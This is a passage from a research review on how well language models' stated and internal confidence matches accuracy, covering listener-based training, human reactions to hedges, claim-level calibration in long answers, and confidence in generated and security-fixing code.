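Readers were also told to ignore what they already knew. This isolates the effect of the text, but people normally combine what they read with what they believe. Suppose a reader is already 60% sure that Marsh studied in Glasgow and reads a biography that also gives 60%. If the reader treats the two as independent evidence, the odds multiply, $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, and the forecast rises to 0.69. But if the reader and the model both got the idea from the same website, the right forecast is still 0.6. Text that is perfectly calibrated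 for a reader with no prior beliefs can therefore make a partly informed reader overconfident. An analyst can test for this by collecting forecasts before and after people read the text.

The trivia and science tests also checked each paragraph against only one question, the one that had prompted it. For a paragraph about tanagers, the question was what type of creature they are. The trained model answered that they are birds, but it also gave a 75% chance that they are brightly colored and a 75% chance that they eat insects and fruit. Neither the test nor the training reward took those percentages into account. This may partly explain why ECE was higher on biographies, where every claim was counted, though biographies were also a new kind of task for the model.

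A stronger test would use several questions for each paragraph, chosen by someone who hasn't read it. Some readers would also get the same paragraphs with the hedges removed. If their forecasts were equally well calibrated, the hedges would not be improving calibration.

### Other methods that train on a listener's response

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, developed a similar method in which a simulated listener accepts or rejects each answer. Mistral 7B wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a second copy of the model acted as the listener. The researchers ranked the four possible outcomes:

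1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The two outcomes in the first line have equal value. The researchers then trained models on pairs of better and worse answers. Because the ranking places accepting an error below rejecting a right answer, it favors cautious wording and may not produce accurate probabilities.

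The listener had trouble following the instruction to ignore its own knowledge, so the researchers removed the answer from the text and left only the surrounding wording. The listener then has to judge how confident the text sounds. This method also covers signals that a table of hedges would miss, such as an authoritative tone or an invented memory of seeing a film in the theater.

Across three models, training raised the AUROC of the listener's judgments by an average of 20.7 points out of 100 and lowered calibration error by 7.8 points. In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones. The trained models also declined to answer more often when they were likely to be wrong.

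Later training methods have often kept the proper scoring rule but applied it to the model's stated confidence instead of a reader's forecasts. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward for the confidence number a model gives after a short answer. Zhang and colleagues use a similar reward in LoVeC for the number after each sentence of a long answer. These methods are simpler and score more of the text, but they rely on readers taking each number at face value.

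### How people respond to model answers

Experiments with ordinary participants suggest that people get little information from unhedged explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 people and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities:

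| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants may have expected the models' usual accuracy, which could explain part of the overestimate. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated.

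A second experiment varied the wording of the hedge ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of the explanation. Stronger wording raised people's confidence, as intended. Longer explanations raised it too, but didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the hedge. A reader test therefore needs to control for length, or a model could change its readers' forecasts by writing more.

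Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at identifying right answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had to give an answer, so recognizing a doubtful one helped little unless they knew a better one. Calibrated wording helped in the earlier decision example because the reader could decline to act.

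A hedge can also prompt readers to look for other evidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, half of the AI answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate, compared with people who saw only unhedged AI answers. General hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

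The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether a particular answer was wrong. Users' accuracy improved anyway, apparently because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, random hedges could have lowered users' accuracy. A rise in users' accuracy is therefore not evidence that the hedges are calibrated.

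Small changes in wording can have large effects. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

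These percentages measure how many readers relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be correct. If every reader took "I'm pretty sure" to mean 0.75, half of them might rely on the answer and half might not, because people differ in how confident they need to be before acting. An analyst who wants to measure calibration has to ask readers for a probability as well as a decision.

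How confident a text sounds can also differ from how likely readers think it is to be right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedged and unhedged AI messages in a shared task. When hedges were placed on exactly the wrong messages, perceived confidence in those messages fell by 50 points, but people's estimates of correctness fell by only 17. A judge that rates only how decisive a text sounds could therefore greatly overestimate how much a hedge changes readers' beliefs.

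Those perfectly placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong messages from 59% to 34% and had no significant effect on acceptance of right ones. The model's own hedges were less precise, with 69% of them on wrong messages. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong messages with a hedge, but also from 87% to 49% for right messages with one. It rose from 56% to 62% for wrong messages without a hedge, which could happen if readers took a missing hedge as a sign of reliability. The changes with the model's own hedges were not statistically significant overall, so the pattern needs a larger test.

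Newer experiments also track what people do after reading. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varies how finely an answer marks its uncertainty and logs whether participants open the linked sources or search the web. Such effects are harder to measure outside the laboratory because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, chat records show what users write next but little about their private beliefs or later decisions. Measuring reader calibration in everyday use would require asking some users for forecasts and following up on their answers.

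## How well models are calibrated on long factual answers

When models write biographies, even the better methods of estimating confidence typically leave an average gap of about 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. Some small models are off by more than 0.4 when they rate their own claims. These results come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the tests of newer models described below use short answers or tasks such as matrix multiplication, so their results may not apply to prose.

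### Biographies and other factual prose

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The prompts asked for biographies of 500 people, answers to 1,140 LongFact questions, and descriptions of 7,917 subjects that came up in real chatbot conversations (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. These are the claim-level ECEs for the three smallest models:

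| Model | Confidence method | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Consistency with 20 samples | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| | P(true) with context | 0.355 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| | Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Mistral 7B | Consistency with 20 samples | 0.137 | 0.084 | 0.127 |
| | P(true) with context | 0.248 | 0.157 | 0.206 |
| | Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.197 |
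| Qwen2 7B | Consistency with 20 samples | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| | P(true) with context | 0.265 | 0.139 | 0.172 |
| | Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.415 | 0.035 | 0.082 |

On biographies, where 40% to 50% of the models' claims were true, the consistency scores were useful despite their errors. Their Brier scores were 0.167 to 0.190, better than the 0.24 to 0.25 or so that a constant guess at each model's accuracy would have scored. The ratings were much worse than the constant guess, with Brier scores of 0.290 to 0.425.

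The ratings' low ECEs on LongFact make them look better than they are. Llama's ratings had less than half the ECE of its consistency scores there, but they ranked claims less well (AUROC 0.67 compared with 0.77) and had a slightly worse Brier score.

Claim-level error was larger than response-level error in 41 of the 45 combinations of model, method and dataset. The size of the gap depended on the type of error. Averaging over the claims in each answer reduced the ECE of Mistral's P(true) scores on biographies from 0.248 to 0.083, but reduced the ECE of its ratings only from 0.445 to 0.414. The ratings were probably too high for nearly every claim, so averaging cancelled out little of the error.

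Llama was less well calibrated when it rated a whole biography at once than when it rated each claim. Its single ratings had a response-level ECE of 0.387, compared with 0.257 for the average of its claim ratings. Part of that gap may arise because a single rating for a whole answer is ambiguous.

### Differences that come from the measurement

The choice of method can affect ECE more than the choice of model. On biographies, Llama's ECE was 0.100 with one of the two consistency formulas described earlier and 0.374 with the other, while the three models differed by less than 0.04 under the better formula.

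The researchers also checked GPT-4o's output on 30 examples and found an error rate of 6.4%, counting missing claims, over-split claims and wrong verdicts. Errors of that size could easily account for the difference between Llama's 0.100 and Qwen's 0.109.

Some studies also adjust the confidences before scoring them. *Atomic Calibration* reports unadjusted confidences, while *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* includes results after rescaling on separate graded data, which reduced ECE from 0.044 to 0.010 for Mistral 7B on trivia questions. A model with a lower adjusted ECE in one study therefore isn't necessarily better calibrated than a model with an unadjusted ECE in another.

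### Factual and open-ended questions

Huang and colleagues, who predict a probability for every possible grade, concluded that models are better calibrated on questions about facts than on more open-ended tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the best result from any confidence method, averaged over the five models:

| Task | Lowest ECE-M | Highest correlation with the grade |
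|---|---|---|
| ASQA: factual questions that need long answers | 0.183 | 0.468 |
| QAMPARI: lists of names | 0.252 | 0.391 |
| ELI5: open-ended explanations | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| CNNDM: news summaries | 0.152 | 0.192 |

The conclusion holds for correlation but not for ECE-M, which was lowest for news summaries. If most summaries received similar marks, a model could predict the usual mark without being able to tell good summaries from bad ones.

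The higher correlations on factual questions may also reflect the confidence method more than the models. The method that worked best on those questions compared sampled answers with one another, and Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to judge between facts than between explanations. The grading also differed, with exact matching for the lists of names and GPT-4 for the other tasks.

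### Short answers as a guide to long ones

Calibration is easier to measure on short answers, but it can be a poor guide to calibration on long ones, even when the facts are the same. In UNCLE, Yang and colleagues asked ten models for the same facts in short and long answers. For nine of the ten, unhedged statements were 3 to 11 percentage points less accurate in the long answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on these statements fell from 86.7% to 75.3%. Readers who trusted its unhedged statements at the rate they were correct in short answers would be overconfident by about 11 percentage points when reading its long ones.

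When the prompt included ten examples of hedged answers, Llama 3 8B hedged 86% of the facts it didn't know in short answers but only 12.5% in long ones. The short answers also became far too cautious, giving only 23% of the facts the model knew.

### Misconceptions and false answers

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* reports that GPT-4o has an ECE of 0.006 on TriviaQA and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Both sets ask short questions, so neither result measures calibration on long answers. The TriviaQA result is also based on agreement between samples, whereas the TruthfulQA result is based on the confidence GPT-4o expressed in words.

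The other reported figures suggest that GPT-4o's ECE of 0.412 reflects underconfidence, although the researchers interpret it as overconfidence, with the model fluently repeating false claims. The average error rate over every confidence cutoff was just 0.002. Good ranking can't explain that low rate, because the confidences ranked answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37. The grader must therefore have marked almost every answer correct. An ECE of 0.412 would then mean that GPT-4o's average confidence was about 0.59 in answers that counted as right. A grader that accepts nearly everything on a test of misconceptions has probably missed some errors, so this result can't show how false premises affect calibration.

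The TriviaQA result is also weaker than its ECE of 0.006 makes it look. GPT-4o's plain token probabilities had a higher ECE (0.090) but separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.765 compared with 0.623) and had a better Brier score (0.163 compared with 0.208). One DeepSeek-R1 result has an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307, although nearly perfect calibration should keep the Brier score at or below about 0.25.

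Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that models overrate false answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, they showed 11 models ready-made answers to questions, about half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were generally overconfident. This task resembles rating the claims in a finished biography, although the models had not written these answers themselves.

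### Obscure subjects

Michael and colleagues also found that models were more overconfident on harder questions. Across all their tests, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. The models' average confidence that the guess was within 1 year was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

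Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people. The researchers think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.9 for famous people, with an average confidence of 0.85, and 0.5 for obscure people, with an average confidence of 0.7. The model is slightly underconfident about the famous people and clearly overconfident about the obscure ones.

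This could explain why the ratings in *Atomic Calibration* were so poor on biographies, but the paper gives a single ECE for people at all levels of popularity. Cherian and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that a filter's error rate varied with the subject's popularity, although grading may account for some of the difference. To find out how much, an analyst would need to grade claims about famous and obscure people by hand and compare calibration in the two groups.

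### Model size

The biography results in *Atomic Calibration* show how much size helped ratings and how little it changed consistency scores:

| Models compared | ECE of ratings | AUROC of ratings | ECE of consistency scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.268 → 0.106 | 0.711 → 0.732 | 0.100 → 0.100 |
| Mistral, 7B and 8x7B | 0.445 → 0.153 | 0.650 → 0.708 | 0.137 → 0.123 |
| Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 0.415 → 0.114 | 0.642 → 0.716 | 0.109 → 0.112 |

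The larger models' ratings were closer to their overall accuracy, but only somewhat better at identifying false claims. Part of the improvement in ECE could come from the larger models making more true claims, because uniformly high ratings are then closer to the accuracy. On LongFact, the small models' ratings already had low ECEs, and the largest Llama and Qwen models had slightly higher ones.

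Huang and colleagues found that larger models were not generally better calibrated. Llama 2 70B had a lower correlation between confidence and grade than the 13B version on all four tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the best answers on ASQA but had the highest ECE-M of the five models, 0.267. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have harmed calibration in some of the models. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 improved all their calibration measures for Llama 2 13B.

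### Position in the answer

*Atomic Calibration* found that ratings and P(true) fell over the course of an answer, but average confidence alone doesn't show whether calibration got worse. If later claims are less accurate, as Fadeeva and colleagues found, lower confidence in them may be correct.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided grading errors by using tasks with one exact long answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing the complement of a DNA strand. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models were more accurate near the beginning of an answer than later. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right.

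To separate the effects of earlier errors and length, the researchers edited the DNA answers partway through and had the model continue. Adding errors lowered the accuracy of the next item, and correcting errors raised it by less. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten items. Length also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that drop occurred within the first 67 items.

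The models' confidence only weakly predicted these errors, with AUROC within a single answer between 0.45 and 0.70 for many models. The size of these effects may differ in prose, because most facts in a biography don't form a sequence the way DNA does. But a biography that starts with the wrong Elin Marsh could go wrong in a similar way.

### Reasoning before answering

Amit and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning, using pairs with the same architecture and size, and tried prompting ordinary models to reason step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% and lowered ECE by 61% in relative terms. In a statistical analysis, higher accuracy accounted for the improvement in ECE, and reasoning had no significant further benefit. Reasoning also lowered AUROC by 23%, meaning that the models' confidence was worse at identifying the remaining errors.

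Results on short tasks vary more:

- In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The chat group included older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3, so reasoning may not be the cause.
- *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) measured how well models matched experts' confidence in statements about climate science. Reasoning models did best, but giving them more time to think made them more overconfident.
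- On the multiple-choice questions used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had ECEs of 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 at its low, standard and high settings. The differences are too small to separate from variation between runs.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* found that extracting claims from DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning added many intermediate statements with poorly calibrated confidences. It recommends extracting claims only from the final answer.

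### Search, research reports and specialist fields

AI agents can be overconfident even when they have tools to look up evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested such agents on question answering. In the test's "clean" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The paper didn't test the same agents without tools, so we can't tell whether searching helped or harmed their calibration.

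Research reports are harder to score. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built an agent that attaches confidences to claims in its reports. They consider calibrating whole reports largely infeasible because no definitive reference answers exist, so they measured calibration on separate search questions. Their agent had a normalized ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4.1. These values aren't comparable with ordinary ECEs and don't show that the claims in the agent's reports are calibrated.

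"Infeasible" is probably too strong, since specialists graded claims from such reports for *DeepFact*, although their labels needed several rounds of correction.

Evidence from medicine and law is limited. Cherian and colleagues' medical results rely on a model that graded its own answers, and Huang and colleagues say their tests didn't cover law, medicine or education. Results from biographies are a weak substitute, because legal and medical claims often depend on conditions such as the jurisdiction or what other drugs a patient takes.

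### Newer models

Bouchard and colleagues tested some of the most recent models in the claim-level studies of prose described so far, but even the newest of these, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

Results on short questions suggest that calibration has improved since then, though not in every model. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' multiple-choice test, ECE fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest ECE, 0.344. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models check claims against a source document, newer models' verdicts are more consistent with their stated confidence, but this doesn't show that the confidence matches accuracy.

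Developers also publish error rates, which don't measure calibration on their own. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, and that 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong answers. Neither result includes the models' confidence in their answers.

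Very low error rates make calibration harder to test. If 0.8% of claims are false, giving every claim a confidence of 0.99 produces an ECE of 0.002 without identifying any errors. Measuring AUROC at this error rate requires an extremely accurate grader. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones, as in the earlier example. Out of 10,000 claims, it would reject 68 of the 80 false ones and 496 true ones. Almost nine in ten rejected claims would be true, so the AUROC would mostly measure whether the model's confidence predicts the grader's mistakes.

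## Confidence in generated functions and edits

Code is easier to grade than prose in one respect, because an analyst can run it and compare its output with the right answer. But the text of a program is a poor guide to what the program does. Suppose a user asks for a function that adds up daily rainfall readings, and a model writes one of these invented lines:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `return sum(rain)` | Adds every reading |
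| `return sum(rain[0:])` | Adds every reading, starting from the first |
| `return sum(rain[1:])` | Skips the first reading |

Studies of code usually assign a single confidence to each function or edit and judge it as a whole, because one wrong character can make an entire program useless. In a biography, by contrast, a wrong date doesn't make the other claims false. Code can also be written in ways that look different but do the same thing.

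### What counts as correct

Researchers use several criteria, and each makes its own kind of mistake:

| Criterion | An output is correct if it | Can reject | Can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Has the same text as a reference solution | Working code with different wording | Errors in the reference |
| Edit progress | Is closer to the reference than the original code was | Working code with different wording | Unfinished or broken edits |
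| Tests | Passes every test supplied | Good code, if a test is faulty | Code that fails on untested inputs |
| Static analysis | Triggers no alarm in software that inspects code without running it | Good code, after a false alarm | Code that no longer does its job |
| Tests and attacks | Passes the tests and resists known attacks | Safe code that fails a test | Code open to other attacks |

The choice of correctness test can change measured accuracy many times over. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 14 open models attempt to fix 1,041 security vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 3.7% to 12.0% of fixes matched the reference exactly, while 40.2% to 72.9% passed static analysis. The models also ranked differently under the two tests. CodeLlama 70B had the most exact matches but the second-lowest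 pass rate, while Qwen2.5 72B had the fewest exact matches but the third-highest pass rate. A confidence of 0.4 on every Qwen fix would have been 0.36 too high under exact match and 0.30 too low under static analysis.

Spiess and colleagues checked whether line completions by GPT-3.5 passed the project's tests and whether they matched the original line. About 33% passed and 24% matched. Roughly half of the completions that passed did not match. Some exact matches failed because of "flaky" tests, whose results vary with conditions such as the network connection. The published percentages are consistent only if these failures made up about 7% of all completions, which would be more than a quarter of the exact matches.

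### Weak tests

A test suite is a grader, so the earlier formula for grading errors applies, with $s$ as the share of correct programs that the suite accepts and $f$ as the share of wrong ones. Weak tests have a high $f$. A rainfall test with readings of 0, 5 and 3 expects a total of 8, and the faulty line passes because the reading it skips is 0. Here is how two invented test suites would distort the results of a perfectly calibrated model:

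| Confidence and true accuracy | Weak tests ($s = 1$, $f = 0.3$) | Flaky tests ($s = 0.9$, $f = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Weak tests inflate measured accuracy most where the model is least often right, so they make this model look underconfident. With a different model, they could hide overconfidence.

Adding tests lowers $f$ only if the new tests trigger the bug. If a bug affects 20% of inputs, the program has a 33% chance of passing five random tests and a 1% chance of passing twenty. If the bug affects only 1% of inputs, the chance of passing twenty tests is still 82%. An analyst can estimate $f$ by having people inspect a sample of the programs that passed. The reference solutions need checking as well. Spiess and colleagues dropped about 75 problems from one benchmark because the reference solution failed its own tests.

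### Completing, writing and repairing code

Spiess and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, on completing lines in real Python projects, writing short functions from descriptions and repairing one-line bugs. When confidence came from token probabilities, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Only 52% of the line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests.

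The researchers tried both the average of the token probabilities and their product. For a function of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.97, the average is 0.97 and the product is 0.05. Neither has any particular reason to match the chance that the function works. The results for GPT-3.5 show the consequences:

| Task | Share passing tests | ECE, average | ECE, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs (Defects4J) | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
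| Completing lines (DyPyBench) | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Writing functions (HumanEval) | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Writing functions (MBPP) | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The average was high on every task, so its ECE fell as the pass rate rose. The product was close to 0 for whole functions, so its ECE was nearly as large as the pass rate. Much of the difference in ECE between tasks therefore reflects how often GPT-3.5 succeeded rather than how well it recognized its mistakes.

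On MBPP, a constant confidence of 0.72 would have a Brier score of $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.20$. The average token probability scored 0.22, so its skill score was negative.

The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which uses graded examples to fit a curve with two settings:

$$\text{new confidence} = \sigma(w\,c + b),$$

where $c$ is the original confidence (or its logarithm), $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the fitting sets $w$ and $b$. On MBPP, this lowered the Brier score of the average token probability to 0.20, the same as the constant guess. If a signal is uninformative, the fitting makes $w$ almost 0 and gives every program nearly the same confidence, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". ECE then falls to almost 0, as it does for any constant guess at the overall accuracy. P(true) held up better on the same problems. One version of it had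 a skill score of 0.11 and an ECE of 0.04 after rescaling.

Across all tasks and signals, rescaling reduced average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but that average includes collapsed signals. The fitted curves also transferred badly between tasks. A curve fitted to line completions lowered the average skill score from 0.12 to −1.28 when applied to whole functions. An analyst therefore needs graded examples of the same kind of task, and in these tests it could take more than 64 of them for rescaling to help.

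The best result for line completion came from showing GPT-3.5 five earlier completions similar to the new one, each marked as passing or failing, before asking whether the new one was correct. This gave a skill score of 0.08, or 0.15 after rescaling, compared with −0.29 when the examples were random.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Comparing sampled answers works for code only if it compares how the programs behave. Semantic entropy normally uses an NLI model to group sampled answers by meaning, but Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Entropy* that this fails for programs. The model was trained on sentences, and it treats programs that look alike as equivalent, even though a difference as small as `rain[0:]` versus `rain[1:]` can change what a program does. On more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, it put every sampled program in one group, which made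 the entropy 0 and the confidence 1 whether or not the code worked.

Their replacement asks a language model whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. The procedure compares each new program with one representative of each existing group, and starts a new group if none is equivalent. With $m$ samples plus the original program, and a share $P(C)$ of the programs in group $C$, the confidence is

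$$1 - \frac{-\sum_C P(C)\,\ln P(C)}{\ln(m+1)}.$$

Suppose a model writes a rainfall function and then ten more versions of it. Six of the ten behave like the original, three skip the first reading and one returns the average. Grouped by behavior, the 11 programs form groups of 7, 3 and 1, so the entropy is 0.86. Dividing by $\ln 11 = 2.40$ and subtracting from 1 gives a confidence of 0.64. A simpler measure, the share of the ten samples equivalent to the original, gives 0.60. As with semantic entropy, the entropy-based confidence would still be 0.64 if the original had been the one program that returned the average, but the simpler measure would be 0.

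Bouchard and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,711 problems. The last column below compares the published Brier scores with a constant guess at each model's accuracy:

| Language | Problems | AUROC | ECE | Models for which it beat a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.04–0.15 | 4 of 5 |
| Java | 386 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.16–0.22 | 1 of 5 |
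| SQL | 270 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.07–0.19 | 4 of 5 |

With the NLI model, entropy had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.58 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Functional entropy or one of its two close variants had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15. But on Java, functional entropy's confidences were usually worse than a constant guess, so they would need rescaling before being used as probabilities.

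Low ECE was misleading here too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs, a length-adjusted sequence probability had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.152 for functional entropy. But functional entropy was better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.58. Gemini solved 91% of these problems, so uniformly high confidence was close to its overall accuracy and gave a low ECE.

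The judge that groups the programs also makes mistakes. When the researchers ran the Python programs, all members gave identical outputs in 96% of the groups with more than one member. The judge more often made the opposite error, separating 10% to 18% of programs from others that gave the same outputs. These splits make confidence too low. An analyst who can run the code safely can group programs by their outputs instead of using the judge, but the inputs must be varied enough to expose the differences. Neither method detects a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

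Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most settings. When even five require too much compute, Bouchard and colleagues recommend a confidence signal based on the model's most uncertain token.

### Different corrections for different edits

The lowest token probability is especially relevant to edits, where most of the output copies existing code. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that fixes the bug has a probability of 0.30, the average is still 0.98, even though the model is uncertain about the fix. Lin and colleagues therefore used the lowest token probability as the confidence score and tested it on bug fixes, vulnerability fixes and edits that carry out a reviewer's comments.

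They also replaced the single Platt curve with several. Their local rescaling groups edits that have similar content and similar confidence, then fits a separate curve to each group. Edits that fit no group get either the overall curve or their original confidence. These are the results for CodeLlama 70B under exact match:

| Task | Signal and rescaling | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes (constant guess: 0.24) | Whole sequence, one curve | 0.03 | 0.24 |
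| | Lowest token, one curve | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | Lowest token, local curves | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Review comments (constant guess: 0.25) | Whole sequence, one curve | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | Lowest token, one curve | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| | Lowest token, local curves | 0.10 | 0.22 |

For bug fixes, the whole-sequence probability had the lowest ECE but did no better than a constant guess. The probability of the least likely token had a skill score of about 0.17, and local curves did not improve it. Local curves helped much more with review comments, which request changes ranging from renaming a variable to redesigning a feature.

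The gains from local curves are probably a best case, because Lin and colleagues report results for the grouping settings that worked best, apparently on the test edits themselves. In a further experiment, 20% to 40% of the new edits were enough to find good settings. But an analyst with that many graded edits could also refit the single curve to them, and it would be fairer to compare the local curves with that refitted curve.

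A correct edit can have a low token probability when a reviewer's comment allows several good edits, because the model may divide its probability among them. This may be why whole-sequence probabilities ranked the review edits slightly better than the lowest token probability did, even though they were worse calibrated.

Local rescaling assigns each edit to at most one group. Multicalibration is a stricter goal that covers overlapping groups, such as Python programs, long programs and programs that use a database. For every group $G$ on a chosen list, it requires

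$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{program in } G) = p.$$

Suppose a model writes equal numbers of Python and Java programs and gives each one a confidence of 0.7. If 80% of the Python programs and 60% of the Java programs work, the model is calibrated overall but underconfident by 0.1 in Python and overconfident by 0.1 in Java. Changing the confidences to 0.8 for Python and 0.6 for Java fixes this, but long programs in both languages may still fail more often than short ones. A multicalibration algorithm repeatedly finds a group whose average confidence differs from its success rate and adjusts the confidences, until no group's gap exceeds a set tolerance. Each additional group needs enough graded programs to distinguish a real gap from chance.

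### Confidence that code is secure

A program can pass its tests and still let an attacker in. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked three models how likely their own code was to be secure. The models first wrote Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks, producing 36,000 samples in all. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted a known attack. The models also wrote fixes for 125 real vulnerabilities in larger projects. The published errors imply these average confidences:

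| Model | Single programs: secure | Confidence | Project fixes: secure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 0.54 | 16% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.24 | 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.26 | 7% | 0.79 |

ECE rose sharply on the project fixes, to 0.70 or more for every model. The share of secure code changed little, so most of the increase came from higher confidence. The models may have rated a fix as secure because it targeted a named vulnerability. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's main results imply higher confidence on the single programs, at 0.60, 0.41 and 0.47.

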